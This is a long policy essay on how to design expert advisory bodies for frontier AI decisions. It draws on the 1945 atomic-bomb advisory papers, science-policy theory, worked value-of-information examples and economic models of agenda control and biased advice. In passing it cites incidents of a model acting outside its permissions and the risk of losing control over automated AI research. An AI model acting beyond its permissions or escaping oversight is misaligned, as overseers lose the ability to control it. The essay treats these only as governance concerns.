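# Designing expert advisory bodies for frontier AI decisions: who answers the questions and who chooses them

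## Two ways of using experts

An expert advisory body, such as a drug-safety committee or a climate panel, is a group of specialists whom a government, regulator or company consults about decisions it will make itself. Governments sometimes ask the experts a particular question and sometimes let them identify the questions that policy should address. Anyone who sets up an advisory body for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has to choose between these arrangements or combine them, and the wording of the founding letter can determine which arrangement is used before anyone has discussed it.

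### June 1945

Within one week of June 1945, American physicists advised in both ways on the same subject. In May, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on the use of the atomic bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Four physicists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, served as its Scientific Panel: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On June 16 they delivered their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), which opens, "You have asked us to comment on the initial use of the new weapon." They reported that some of their colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration and others wanted immediate military use. Their own view was that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

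Five days earlier, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished a paper that nobody in Washington had requested. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they disclaimed any authority on national policy and wrote as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". They wanted the government to treat the bomb's use "as a problem of long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

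Their argument went roughly like this. The United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and no country could corner the world's uranium. Having more bombs than an enemy would not help much either, since the enemy could still strike first and destroy the major cities. So the country's safety depended on an international agreement, and an agreement depended on trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would use up. If agreement looked achievable, the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If agreement looked hopeless, then even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner. An early surprise attack came out badly on both assumptions. (They gave other countries three or four years to overcome the American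 head start. The first Soviet test came in August 1949.)

The four panel members had also considered a demonstration, but rejected it because they could think of none "likely to bring an end to the war". Franck's group judged the same option mainly by how it would affect a later agreement on arms control. Both judgements could be correct, and no further fact about the bomb would have settled which mattered more. The two groups differed in framing, which means deciding what the problem is, which options count and which outcomes matter.

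The panel is an example of a *commissioned body*, a group of experts that answers a decision-maker's questions. The *requester* is the minister, regulator, legislature or company entitled to ask those questions. Franck's committee is an example of an *agenda-setting body*, a group of experts that chooses or frames the questions it puts to decision-makers. The committee was unofficial and had no standing beyond its members' reputations, but governments can also create such bodies.

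The history does not fit these definitions neatly. The Interim Committee's official function, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), already covered "post war research, development and controls", and the panel's members were told they had complete freedom to give their views on any phase of the subject. They used some of that freedom when they also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. Franck's group added, without being asked, that the first use should be judged mainly by its effect on a later agreement on control.

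The committee had also largely made up its mind before either paper arrived. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence raised the idea of a demonstration on May 31, and the group turned it down because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the shock value might be lost. On June 6 Stimson told President Truman that the committee wanted an attack as soon as possible and without warning. The panel gave its answer on June 16, and the committee agreed with it on June 21. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later recalled that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the world that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves was not a neutral witness, but the dates are consistent with his account.

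Franck did worse, according to the same museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). He took the paper to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton, a member of the panel, attached a cover note criticising it. Historians do not know whether Stimson ever read it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the paper, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". The case shows how the two arrangements differ, but it offers almost no evidence of which works better, because there is little sign that either paper changed the decision.

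### Four jobs

The path from a problem to a decision can be split into four jobs: noticing the problem, framing it, answering questions about it, and deciding what to do.

| Job | With a commissioned body | With an agenda-setting body |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The requester | The experts |
| Framing | Mostly the requester | The experts |
| Answering | The experts | The experts, or others whom the decision-maker asks |
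| Deciding | The requester | The decision-maker |

The bottom row is the same in both columns. An agenda-setting body has more influence than a commissioned one, but it does not get to decide, and people who object to "rule by experts" sometimes run the two together. (Whether unelected specialists should even frame public problems is a fair objection, and it belongs with the question of who sits on such bodies.)

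The table includes the word "mostly" because experts rarely answer exactly the question they were asked. In August 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Interim Committee asked the same four physicists about the scope and programme of future atomic work. Their reply, the *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945), also addressed national security in general and urged the government to seek the international arrangements that would make future wars impossible, although two months earlier the physicists had claimed no "special competence" in political and military problems. Perhaps they were right to speak up. Requesters should expect experts to go beyond the question, whether they want only the answer or are hoping for a warning they haven't asked for.

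### Where the distinction comes from

The oldest version is the slogan that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Connor (2009), in *When ministers have a beef with scientists*, credits it to Winston Churchill, while Administrative Law Matters, in *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise*, uses it to sum up the views of the British political theorist Harold Laski, whose essay *The limitations of the expert* appeared in Harper's Magazine in December 1930. Laski complained that, as a result of specialising, the expert discounts experience that does not match his own, dislikes views expressed in unfamiliar terms, and "rarely understands the plain man". On that account, experts are useful when someone else is in charge but of doubtful value when they are in command. Judging by a 2015 survey of committee members reported in *Politicians in white coats* (2018), the slogan describes British practice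 fairly well.

But the slogan combines two rules, that experts should not decide and that they should not speak until somebody asks them. In a 1958 article that Connor quotes, the physicist Hans Bethe accepted the first rule and rejected the second. He had watched people use the phrase to silence physicists who worried about the hydrogen bomb. He thought scientists had a duty to make their opinion known to the government, but that the government had the last word and scientists should then abide by it. In terms of the four jobs, Bethe wanted scientists to share in noticing and framing, and left deciding to the government. This is also the basic case for an agenda-setting body, and it accepts the point Laski cared about most, that experts should not decide.

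Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and sociologist, treated the subject more generally in 1963. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) summarises his three models. In the decisionist model, politicians who know little science dominate a professional administration. In the technocratic model, a specialised and scientifically informed administration dominates the politicians. In the pragmatic model, the two sides work together without a hierarchy.

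The decisionist model is close to "on tap", in that politicians choose the ends and experts find the means. Habermas worried that under technocracy politicians could keep the formal power to decide but lose any real choice, because the experts' account of what is feasible and necessary would leave only one option. He leaned toward the pragmatic model, in which what is technically possible changes what people want, what people want redirects the research, and the public takes part in the exchange. This model doesn't fit neatly into either of the two arrangements, because a question that keeps changing while experts work on it has no single author. A body can be built for this kind of exchange, but it will have to combine features of both arrangements.

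Sager ran a rough test of the models with a written survey of the Swiss cantons about their alcohol prevention policies. The best overall results came where administrators dominated and had strong ties to the scientific community. This is weak evidence against the idea that a clean separation between officials and scientists produces the best policy, since there are only 26 cantons and the survey covered one field of policy.

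Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, asked what an individual expert can choose to be. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he described four roles:

- The pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions that a decision-maker has asked, and stays out of the choice itself.
- The issue advocate argues for a particular option.
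- The honest broker lays out the range of options, so that decision-makers can choose among them by their own values.

Pielke's science arbiter matches the commissioned body fairly well, but his honest broker does not match the agenda-setting body. He sorted experts by how their advice affects the range of choice, and a requester can commission a survey of options. The 1945 papers show how much the two classifications can differ. Stimson's panel was a commissioned body, yet it ended as an issue advocate. It left only one option, and its use of the word "acceptable" rested on a judgment that physics could not supply. Franck's group raised a neglected outcome and then argued hard against one course of action, so it was part broker and part advocate. Someone designing a body therefore has to decide separately who picks the question and whether the answer should be a recommendation or a set of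 options.

Sheila Jasanoff's work complicates all the views above. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientific committees that advise two American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. She found that agencies, advisers and their critics negotiated the line between science and policy case by case, rather than following one already set. They had reasons to care where it fell, because calling a matter "science" gives the experts more say over it, while calling it "policy" gives the officials more. The advice that fared best politically tended to come from arrangements that left agencies and advisers some room to negotiate that line.

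An example in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (Hilgartner, 2000) shows why the line between the two uses moves. Suppose a minister asks a committee whether genetically modified foods are safe, which looks like a question for a science arbiter. To answer it, the committee has to decide how strong the evidence of risk is, which scientists to believe when they disagree, and how much evidence would justify a change. The last decision is at least partly a judgement about which mistakes would be worse.

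Pielke and Jasanoff both reject the idea that facts alone dictate policy, but they differ on how often a science arbiter can be useful. Pielke thought the role could work when people broadly share their goals and research can answer the question. Jasanoff's cases suggest that such questions are rarer in regulation than the people asking for advice assume.

Jasanoff seems to have the stronger argument on this point, which is a good reason to define the two arrangements by who chooses the question. An outsider can check who chose it by reading the letter of request or the remit (the written statement of what a body may or must examine), without first deciding which parts of the subject count as science.

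### The frontier AI decisions

Four kinds of decision matter most here. The first is whether to release a new model, and to whom. The second is where to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The third is how far to let AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement. The fourth is how to respond to incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model acting outside its permissions. For the most part, the companies that build the models make all four decisions.

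*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described frontier development in September 2025 as a private activity with very little government oversight. California's SB 53, signed later that month, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act puts comparable duties on providers of the most capable models. But companies still make the first choice of a release date or a threshold, and their choices can differ a good deal. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the companies' frameworks, OpenAI's called for new safety evaluations each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

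Hastings-Woodhouse also proposed that, if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI, a board of technical experts should have legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. This board would make decisions rather than give advice, so it is neither a commissioned body nor an agenda-setting one. The proposal rests partly on the observation that the technical teams working directly with a model will be the first to know of a new danger. This matters for advisory bodies too, because an outside body with every right to raise the alarm still cannot notice much unless somebody inside the company tells it.

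## Deciding which arrangement a decision needs

Someone with a particular decision in mind, such as whether to release a model, can choose between the two arrangements by asking whether the question is known, the aims are agreed, the list of options is complete, and the evidence can settle the matter in time. If all four answers are yes, a commissioned body will do. If any answer is no, some framing remains to be done, though not necessarily by experts.

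The order matters because nobody can commission an answer without a question, or rank options without knowing what they are meant to achieve. An answer is worth commissioning only if it could change which option the decision-maker picks.

All four questions go back to an older argument about why some public problems are hard for experts to solve. In 1973 two planning theorists, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, called such problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of mathematics and engineering. Hoppe and Turnbull reproduce Rittel and Webber's list of ten properties in *The politicality of problem structuring*, and four of them closely match the questions above. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, nobody can list them all, and no immediate or final test shows whether a solution worked.

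The label "wicked" lumps together difficulties that have different remedies. In *Coping with intractable controversies* (1995), Hisschemöller and Hoppe separated two of them, uncertainty about the relevant knowledge and disagreement over norms and values. Combining these gives four types of problem. Tuinstra and de Wit describe the role scientists play in each type in their textbook chapter *The Complexity of Environmental Problems*.

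| Type of problem | Knowledge | Aims | Role of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Certain | Agreed | Solve the problem |
| Moderately structured (ends) | Uncertain | Agreed | Advocate a solution |
| Moderately structured (means) | Certain | Disputed | Mediate |
| Unstructured | Uncertain | Disputed | Recognise the problem |

A commissioned body suits a structured problem, and an agenda-setting body suits an unstructured one, but many hard cases fall in between. The grid also doesn't account for a missing option, which can matter more than either of the things it covers.

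### Is the question known?

A question is known if the requester can write it down and different experts, reading it separately, would set out to find the same thing. Hoppe (2017) describes a clear case in *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design*. In 2002 the Dutch government decided to cut by 25% the administrative costs that its rules imposed on citizens and firms. The housing and environment ministry calculated that its own rules cost citizens and firms €1,765 million a year, concluded that it had to remove €505 million of this, and assigned each team a group of laws. People could disagree about which rules to cut, but everyone knew what the teams had to find.

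Other problems begin as complaints that nobody has yet turned into a question. Hoppe advises policy designers to treat every problem as unstructured at first, and to spend up to a third or even half of their analysis and design time finding the right problem. This rule of thumb makes little sense after a model is stolen, when officials have hours to respond, but it seems about right for a capability threshold that may stand for years.

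The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) similarly matches arrangements to what British departments need. A department that has identified a gap in its knowledge can commission research or a policy review. One that needs its established thinking challenged can use an advisory group, an expert network or researchers on secondment, but departments in this position often believe they only have a gap in their knowledge.

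### Are the aims agreed?

Pielke's best-known test concerns values. He asks readers to imagine fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming and must decide what to do. They all want to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is heading and how soon it will arrive. He then imagines the same people deciding whether their community should permit abortion, where no amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides together. Pielke (2007) concludes in *Values*, a chapter of *The Honest Broker*, that science plays a different role when people share values and uncertainty is low than when neither is true. David Pannell warns in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) that while people in the tornado case use information to compare the alternatives, each side in the abortion case picks out whatever supports the position it already holds.

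Disagreement about aims alone is not a reason to create an agenda-setting body. Experts have no special authority over what a country should want, and having them frame questions instead of answering them doesn't give them any. They can, however, give *conditional advice* of the form "if you want this outcome, or assume this, then that follows". A requester can commission such advice while the debate about aims continues elsewhere.

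Jasanoff, reviewing Pielke's book in American Scientist (2008), thought that he separated the two kinds of politics too firmly. New knowledge keeps moving issues from one to the other, as when carbon-heavy habits that once looked like lifestyle choices came to look harmful. She also argued that experts can calm a conflict over values by narrowing the choice. Her example was Britain's Warnock Commission, whose 1984 report on embryo research set a fourteen-day limit, up to which researchers could work on embryos under state regulation. Biology alone did not determine that limit, and Jasanoff's condition for such exercises was that the membership be balanced and fairly representative. So when aims conflict, experts may help negotiate a settlement, but a panel chosen only for technical skill is the wrong body for the task.

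### Is the list of options complete?

A list of options usually reflects one way of seeing the problem. Hoppe shows this with car traffic. People with a green outlook think there is too much demand for travel, and propose to stop its growth or spread it over different times and places. People who trust technology propose other modes of transport or new kinds of infrastructure. Free-market thinkers want more roads where drivers demand them, or a charge per mile in place of a general road tax. Many of these six approaches are compatible, but a minister who asks a committee where to build roads will hear about only one of them.

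A requester who suspects that a short list of options has gaps can commission a survey of options, so a short list does not always require an agenda-setting body. The case is harder when the requester's own definition of the problem hides options, as in the road question. Someone else then needs the right to say that the question is too narrow.

Pielke notes in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary because advocacy groups together already cover the available choices. As a quick first check, a designer can collect what the developers, their critics, the security agencies and the likely users of a model each propose, and see whether every proposal appears on the requester's list. This will catch options that officials have ignored, though not ones that nobody has thought of.

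### Can the evidence settle the matter in time?

Some questions of fact cannot be settled by any practical experiment. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called these questions trans-scientific because they can be stated in the language of science but not answered by it. His first example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect was proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly would take about eight billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

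Weinberg's second example is closer to frontier AI. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by adding up the ways components could fail, and got figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted these figures because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every possible failure. Nobody could check the rate directly either, since that might mean running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

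A single decision can contain both kinds of question. Scientists could determine that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, the result would be a catastrophe unless there were further safeguards. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Weinberg wanted scientists first to answer every question they could settle fairly quickly and without disproportionate expense, and to leave the rest to politics or to formal hearings in which opposing experts faced questions.

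A letter to the journal Minerva, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. If the obstacle is current knowledge, it may be worth commissioning the research now and deciding later, but if no feasible study would help, waiting only adds the harm of delay.

Weinberg also described a third way out of a dispute, which is to find a new option that makes the disputed question much less important. The dispute over how much radiation a reactor could safely emit died down when engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the old limit or less, even though nobody had found out how dangerous the old limit was.

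### What an answer is worth, and what an option is worth

This example uses invented numbers. A company has a new model that is dangerous with probability 0.2. Releasing the model does 100 units of harm if it is dangerous and none if it is safe. Delaying the release does 10 units of harm whether or not the model is dangerous. The list of options contains only release and delay.

- Release has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20.
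- Delay has an expected cost of 10, so it is the better choice.

Now suppose that experts can tell for certain whether the model is dangerous. They report danger one time in five, and the company then delays at a cost of 10. Otherwise it releases the model at no cost. The expected cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so the perfect answer is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

Real experts make mistakes. Suppose they are right 80% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe.

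- They report danger with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Half of these reports are correct (0.16 out of 0.32), so release would cost 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average. The company delays, at a cost of 10.
- They report safety with probability 0.68. The model is still dangerous in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of all cases, so the chance of danger after such a report is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 5.9%. Release costs about 5.9 on average, which is less than 10, so the company releases.
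- The expected cost is 0.32 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 3.2 + 4 = 7.2.

The 80% answer is therefore worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, about a third as much as the perfect one.

Next, suppose nobody answers the question, but somebody points out that the company could release the model in stages, starting with a small group of users. This costs 3, plus another 5 if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4. Finding this option is worth 10 − 4 = 6, more than twice as much as the 80% answer, even though the company still doesn't know whether its model is dangerous.

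The two kinds of help also interact. This table gives the expected cost of the best choice in each situation.

| Options on the list | No answer | 80% answer | Perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, delay | 10 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Release, delay, staged release | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |

With staged release on the list, the 80% answer is worth nothing. After a report of danger, staging costs 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, against 10 for delay. After a report of safety it costs about 3.3, against about 5.9 for full release. The company stages the release whatever the experts report. Lecture slides for the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* give the general rule: information that leaves the choice unchanged has no value, and perfect information sets the upper limit on what any expert's answer can be worth. Here that limit falls from 8 to 2.4 once the third option appears. (With a perfect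 answer, the company stages a dangerous model at a cost of 8 and fully releases a safe one, and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.)

Reading down the columns shows the value of framing. Finding staged release saves 6 when there is no answer, 3.2 when the answer is 80% accurate, and only 0.4 when it is perfect. Framing is worth more when answers are unreliable, and it has value only if a good option is missing.

If the experts are right with probability *a* and the company follows their report, its expected cost is 10 × (0.2*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*)) for the delays plus 100 × 0.2(1 − *a*) for the dangerous models it releases, which comes to 28 − 26*a*. This equals the cost of staged release, 4, when *a* is about 0.92. If *a* is below about 0.69, the expected cost is more than 10, the cost of delaying, so the company should ignore the experts and delay.

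The example favors framing in two ways. First, staged release has a lower cost than delay even when the model is dangerous. If staging a dangerous model added 35 to the cost instead of 5, the expected cost of staged release would be 3 + 7 = 10, and finding that option would be worth nothing. Second, the example assumes that the search succeeds. If an agenda-setting body has only some chance of finding the option, its expected value is 6 times that chance, which exceeds the value of the 80% answer only when the chance is above 2.8 / 6, or about 47%. Neither value accounts for the cost of running the body or the time it takes.

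The same numbers show when a disagreement about aims matters. Suppose a second decision-maker accepts the 20% estimate but puts the harm from a dangerous release at 40 instead of 100. For this person the expected loss is 8 from release and 10 from delay, so the two disagree about what to do. With the 80% answer they would agree, because both would delay after a report of danger and release after a report of safety. Staged release also ends the dispute, because both prefer it to the other two options. Pannell is right that science cannot resolve conflicting values, but people can often agree on what to do without resolving them. A disagreement about aims matters when people would still disagree about what to do after getting a good answer and a longer list of options, as they would in the abortion case.

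### Two frontier AI questions

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two months, and a regulator wants to know whether ten skilled testers, working for three weeks, can get past the model's safeguards and obtain usable help with any task on a named list.

This testing is ready to commission. Different experts would do it in roughly the same way, and it fits into the time available. The company, the regulator and their critics weigh misuse differently, but they all want the safeguards to hold. The options are full release, release to vetted customers first, and holding the model back for repairs, and the parties have checked that list against one another's proposals. Most importantly, the result can change the choice, because the company has said it will not go ahead with full release if the testers get past the safeguards.

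The wording avoids the question of whether the model is safe because, as Weinberg said of environmental hazards, no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless. If ten testers fail in three weeks, that result is useful, but it falls well short of showing that the model is safe.

The question "How far should companies let AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement?" meets none of the four criteria.

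People who ask about automated AI research may be worried about how much of the work the systems do, how fast research then moves, or whether staff could still understand and stop it, and each worry leads to a different investigation. Their aims also conflict. Some mainly want the benefits sooner or fear that a rival country will get there first, while others would give up a lot of speed to keep control. The debate easily narrows to allowing the practice or banning it, though a government could also require a person to approve certain experiments, cap the computing power available to unsupervised systems, or make companies report how much research they have handed over. Nobody has good grounds for thinking that this list is complete. The evidence is weak where it matters most. There are no past cases of losing control over automated research from which to calculate a rate, and as with the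 reactors, nobody can show that the experts have thought of every way to fail. Tests on today's systems may also be a poor guide to the systems that those systems help to build.

If a minister asked a panel whether automated AI research is "safe", its members would be framing the problem while appearing to report a fact, as Hilgartner's committee on genetically modified foods did. It is better to give the framing openly to an agenda-setting body, even though experts who frame a problem gain some power over the outcome.

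Parts of the question can be answered now, though. A regulator could commission a count of the experiments a company ran last quarter without prior review, or a test of how quickly its staff can halt experiments in progress. The regulator could collect these figures before anyone settles the larger question, and an agenda-setting body would want them anyway.

### Who applies the tests, and when

The test for missing options is the weak point, because somebody has to judge whether the list is incomplete, and the person who wrote it is badly placed to do so. The calculation doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can work out an option's value before somebody has thought of it. Until then, a designer can only guess the odds that a search would find a good option, so the 47% figure may be more useful in practice than the 6.

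Requesters also have an incentive to answer yes too often, because a structured problem is easier to manage and its answer is easier to defend. Hoppe and Turnbull describe the pull towards structured problems as almost like gravity, and add that people in power sometimes present a messy problem as a tidy one on purpose. Hisschemöller and Hoppe studied fights over where to put hazardous-waste plants, and argued that controversies become intractable when policymakers persist in working on the wrong problem. This is a good reason to have someone outside the requester's office apply the tests, and to start from Hoppe's presumption that the problem is unstructured. However, a regulator who treats every routine safety test as an open question will get fewer tests done.

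A decision can also change type while people are studying it. Hoppe and Turnbull argue that the same problem may look unstructured at one time and structured at another, so wickedness is not a fixed property of certain problems. Tuinstra and de Wit add that research is likely to alter the issue being studied. Testers may find a danger that nobody had listed, which reopens a settled question, or a vague worry may narrow to something that a laboratory can measure in a month.

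So the designer should apply the tests again whenever a result comes in or a new option appears, and should stop any work that can no longer change the decision. In the example above, a company that ordered the 80% answer and learned of staged release halfway through should cancel the order, because the experts' report could no longer change what it does.

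## Finding out who controls the agenda and what that control is worth

If a requester's list of options is incomplete, someone else must be able to put a new question or option to the decision-maker. *Agenda control* is the power to decide which questions or options reach the decision-maker. Experts may hold this power, as may the minister who writes their remit or the *secretariat*, the staff who prepare a body's agenda, papers and drafts. Economists have built models that quantify its value to the holder, and research on British and Norwegian committees gives some idea of who holds it in practice.

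### One proposal, accept or reject

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, a legal fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. The officials want to spend as much as possible and know what the voters want, so they propose the largest budget that a majority will prefer to the fallback.

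The same reasoning applies to one minister and a panel of experts. Suppose the rules on releasing new models can have any strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban). There are no rules now, the minister wants 4, and the experts want 9. The minister dislikes overshooting 4 as much as undershooting it by the same amount, and accepts a proposal that is just as good as the status quo.

- If the minister can only accept or reject, the experts can get 8. The status quo is 4 points from what the minister wants, and so is 8.
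- If the minister can amend the proposal, the result is 4, whatever the experts propose.
- If the status quo is 3 and the minister cannot amend, the experts can get only 5, because the minister is already within one point of the ideal.

More generally, with a status quo of *q* between 0 and 4, the experts can get 8 − *q*. The minister would choose 4, so control over the proposal is worth 4 − *q* points to the experts, falling to zero when the status quo reaches 4. Above 4, the experts use their control by proposing nothing. If the status quo is 6, for example, the minister would reject anything stricter, so the experts make no proposal, and a minister who can act only on a proposal is stuck with 6.

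In the first case the rules are twice as strict as the minister wanted, which leaves the minister no better off than with no rules. The figure of 8 depends on the assumption that the minister minds excess strictness and laxity equally. If the minister minded excess strictness twice as much, the experts could get only 6.

Evidence from Oregon supports the point about fallbacks. Before 1987, school districts often faced zero or very low spending if voters rejected a levy. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

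A decent fallback may protect a single minister better than it protects a legislature. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a person who sets the agenda and can make several proposals in a row, each voted on against the result of the previous votes. Under fairly general conditions, that person gets exactly what they want, regardless of the starting point. In a legislature, a different majority can approve each step. The lone minister in the example would never knowingly end at 9, because 9 is 5 points from the minister's ideal and having no rules is only 4 points away.

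Advisory bodies almost never have the power that Romer and Rosenthal describe, because a minister can amend advice, ignore it or ask somebody else. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that everybody knows the consequences of every proposal, which leaves out the reason for consulting experts. So the 8 is best read as an upper limit. However, a minister who is allowed to amend advice may be unable to do so if there are only hours to decide or nobody else in the department can draft a technical measure.

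Both problems arise when somebody steals a frontier model. Doing nothing is also very bad in that case, so whoever drafts the only proposal has a lot of power. One easy precaution is to agree in advance on a tolerable holding measure, such as suspending outside access to the affected systems until the minister has heard from more than one source. Rejecting the proposal then leaves the minister near 3 on the scale instead of at 0.

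### What a biased adviser can get across

Experts who have no control over proposals can still slant what they report. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different outcome, and can send any message without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. They showed that such an adviser will not report the exact finding, so the decision-maker can learn at most which of several ranges it falls in.

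In the simplest version, an AI model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the danger, and the experts want it higher by a fixed amount *b*, their bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. If the regulator believed the experts' exact figures, the experts would add *b* to each one. The regulator would learn to subtract it, the experts would add more, and the regulator could no longer learn anything from the figures.

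Reporting ranges can still work if the experts have no reason to report the wrong one. The regulator responds to each range by choosing its midpoint. When the danger lies on the boundary between two ranges, the experts must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so the point they want, *b* above the boundary, must be halfway between them. If the lower range has length *s* and the upper range has length *t*, the midpoints are *s*/2 below the boundary and *t*/2 above it, and the point halfway between them is (*t* − *s*)/4 above it. Setting this equal to *b* gives *t* = *s* + 4*b*, so each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*.

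If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Ranges the regulator can distinguish | Cut in the regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 92% |
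| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0% |

Even the two-message advice removes most of the error, so a moderately biased panel is still well worth consulting. The ranges also get wider toward the top, so a panel known to be cautious is much more informative when it reports low danger than when it reports high danger. If a panel is biased in the other direction, perhaps because its members work closely with developers, its warnings are more informative.

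The table shows the maximum number of messages. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the full theorem: if *N* ranges are possible, so is every smaller number. This includes a single range, in which case the regulator ignores the experts and they have no reason to be informative.

Real panels differ from this adviser in ways that mostly help the regulator. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the decision-maker cannot check the adviser's message, whereas a real panel can publish its evidence, other laboratories can repeat its tests, and its members can disagree publicly. A panel that will advise again next year also has a reputation to protect. However, the regulator in the model knows the exact size of the adviser's bias, which no real regulator does. The limit on messages therefore matters little for the result of a safety test that others can rerun, but much more for a judgement that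 nobody can check, such as the probability that a company will lose control of automated research.

The regulator in this example would do better to let the experts decide. With a bias of 0.1, they would overshoot by 0.1 every time, giving an average squared error of 0.01, compared with about 0.031 when the regulator acts on their two-message advice. A government might delegate within limits, for instance by letting a technical agency choose from an approved list of safeguards. That raises the problem of who knows which safeguards could go on the list.

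### Options that only the experts know about

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, use the example of a company's procurement manager. The procurement manager knows of products that senior management has never heard of, and decides which ones to mention. Senior management then approves a list, which can include only products it knows about, and the procurement manager later picks one from the list to suit the job.

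Auster and Pavoni found that a biased expert in this position often does best by mentioning the mild and the extreme options and hiding the moderate ones. In their version with the same scale from 0 to 1 and a bias *b* of 0.1, a fully informed superior would approve everything up to 1 − 2*b* = 0.8. If the superior knows of no options near 0.8, the expert hides those within 2(√2 − 1)*b*, or about 0.08, on either side of it. The superior can then cap the list at about 0.72 or also approve the option at about 0.88. These are equally far from 0.8, so the superior is indifferent, and Auster and Pavoni assume that the superior then chooses what the expert prefers. The strictest permitted option therefore rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, although everything the expert mentioned was true.

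The remedy is fairly easy. If the superior already knows of the option at 0.8, the expert gains nothing by hiding options and reveals them all. If the superior instead knows of an option 0.03 away from 0.8, the expert can hide only options closer to 0.8 than that. So a minister doesn't need to know as much as the experts. The minister only needs to have heard of one sensible middle course, such as the staged release of a model, from somebody who doesn't share the experts' bias.

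In Auster and Pavoni's model, the superior lists what the expert may do. If the superior instead listed only what the expert may *not* do, the expert would never mention a new option, because the expert could already use any option not on the list and mentioning it would only risk a ban. Auster and Pavoni also considered letting the expert come back with a new option once the job is known. In the numerical example, this helps the superior if the closest option the superior already knows is within about 0.12 of 0.8. If it is farther away, the superior does worse, because an expert who can come back later holds back more at the start.

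Some evidence for this behaviour comes from finance. Auster and Pavoni collected reports from about 1,400 customers of the Italian retail investment industry and found that advisers offered less knowledgeable customers fewer products, which the customers also perceived as more extreme. The data were self-reported, and selling investments for commission differs greatly from serving on a government panel.

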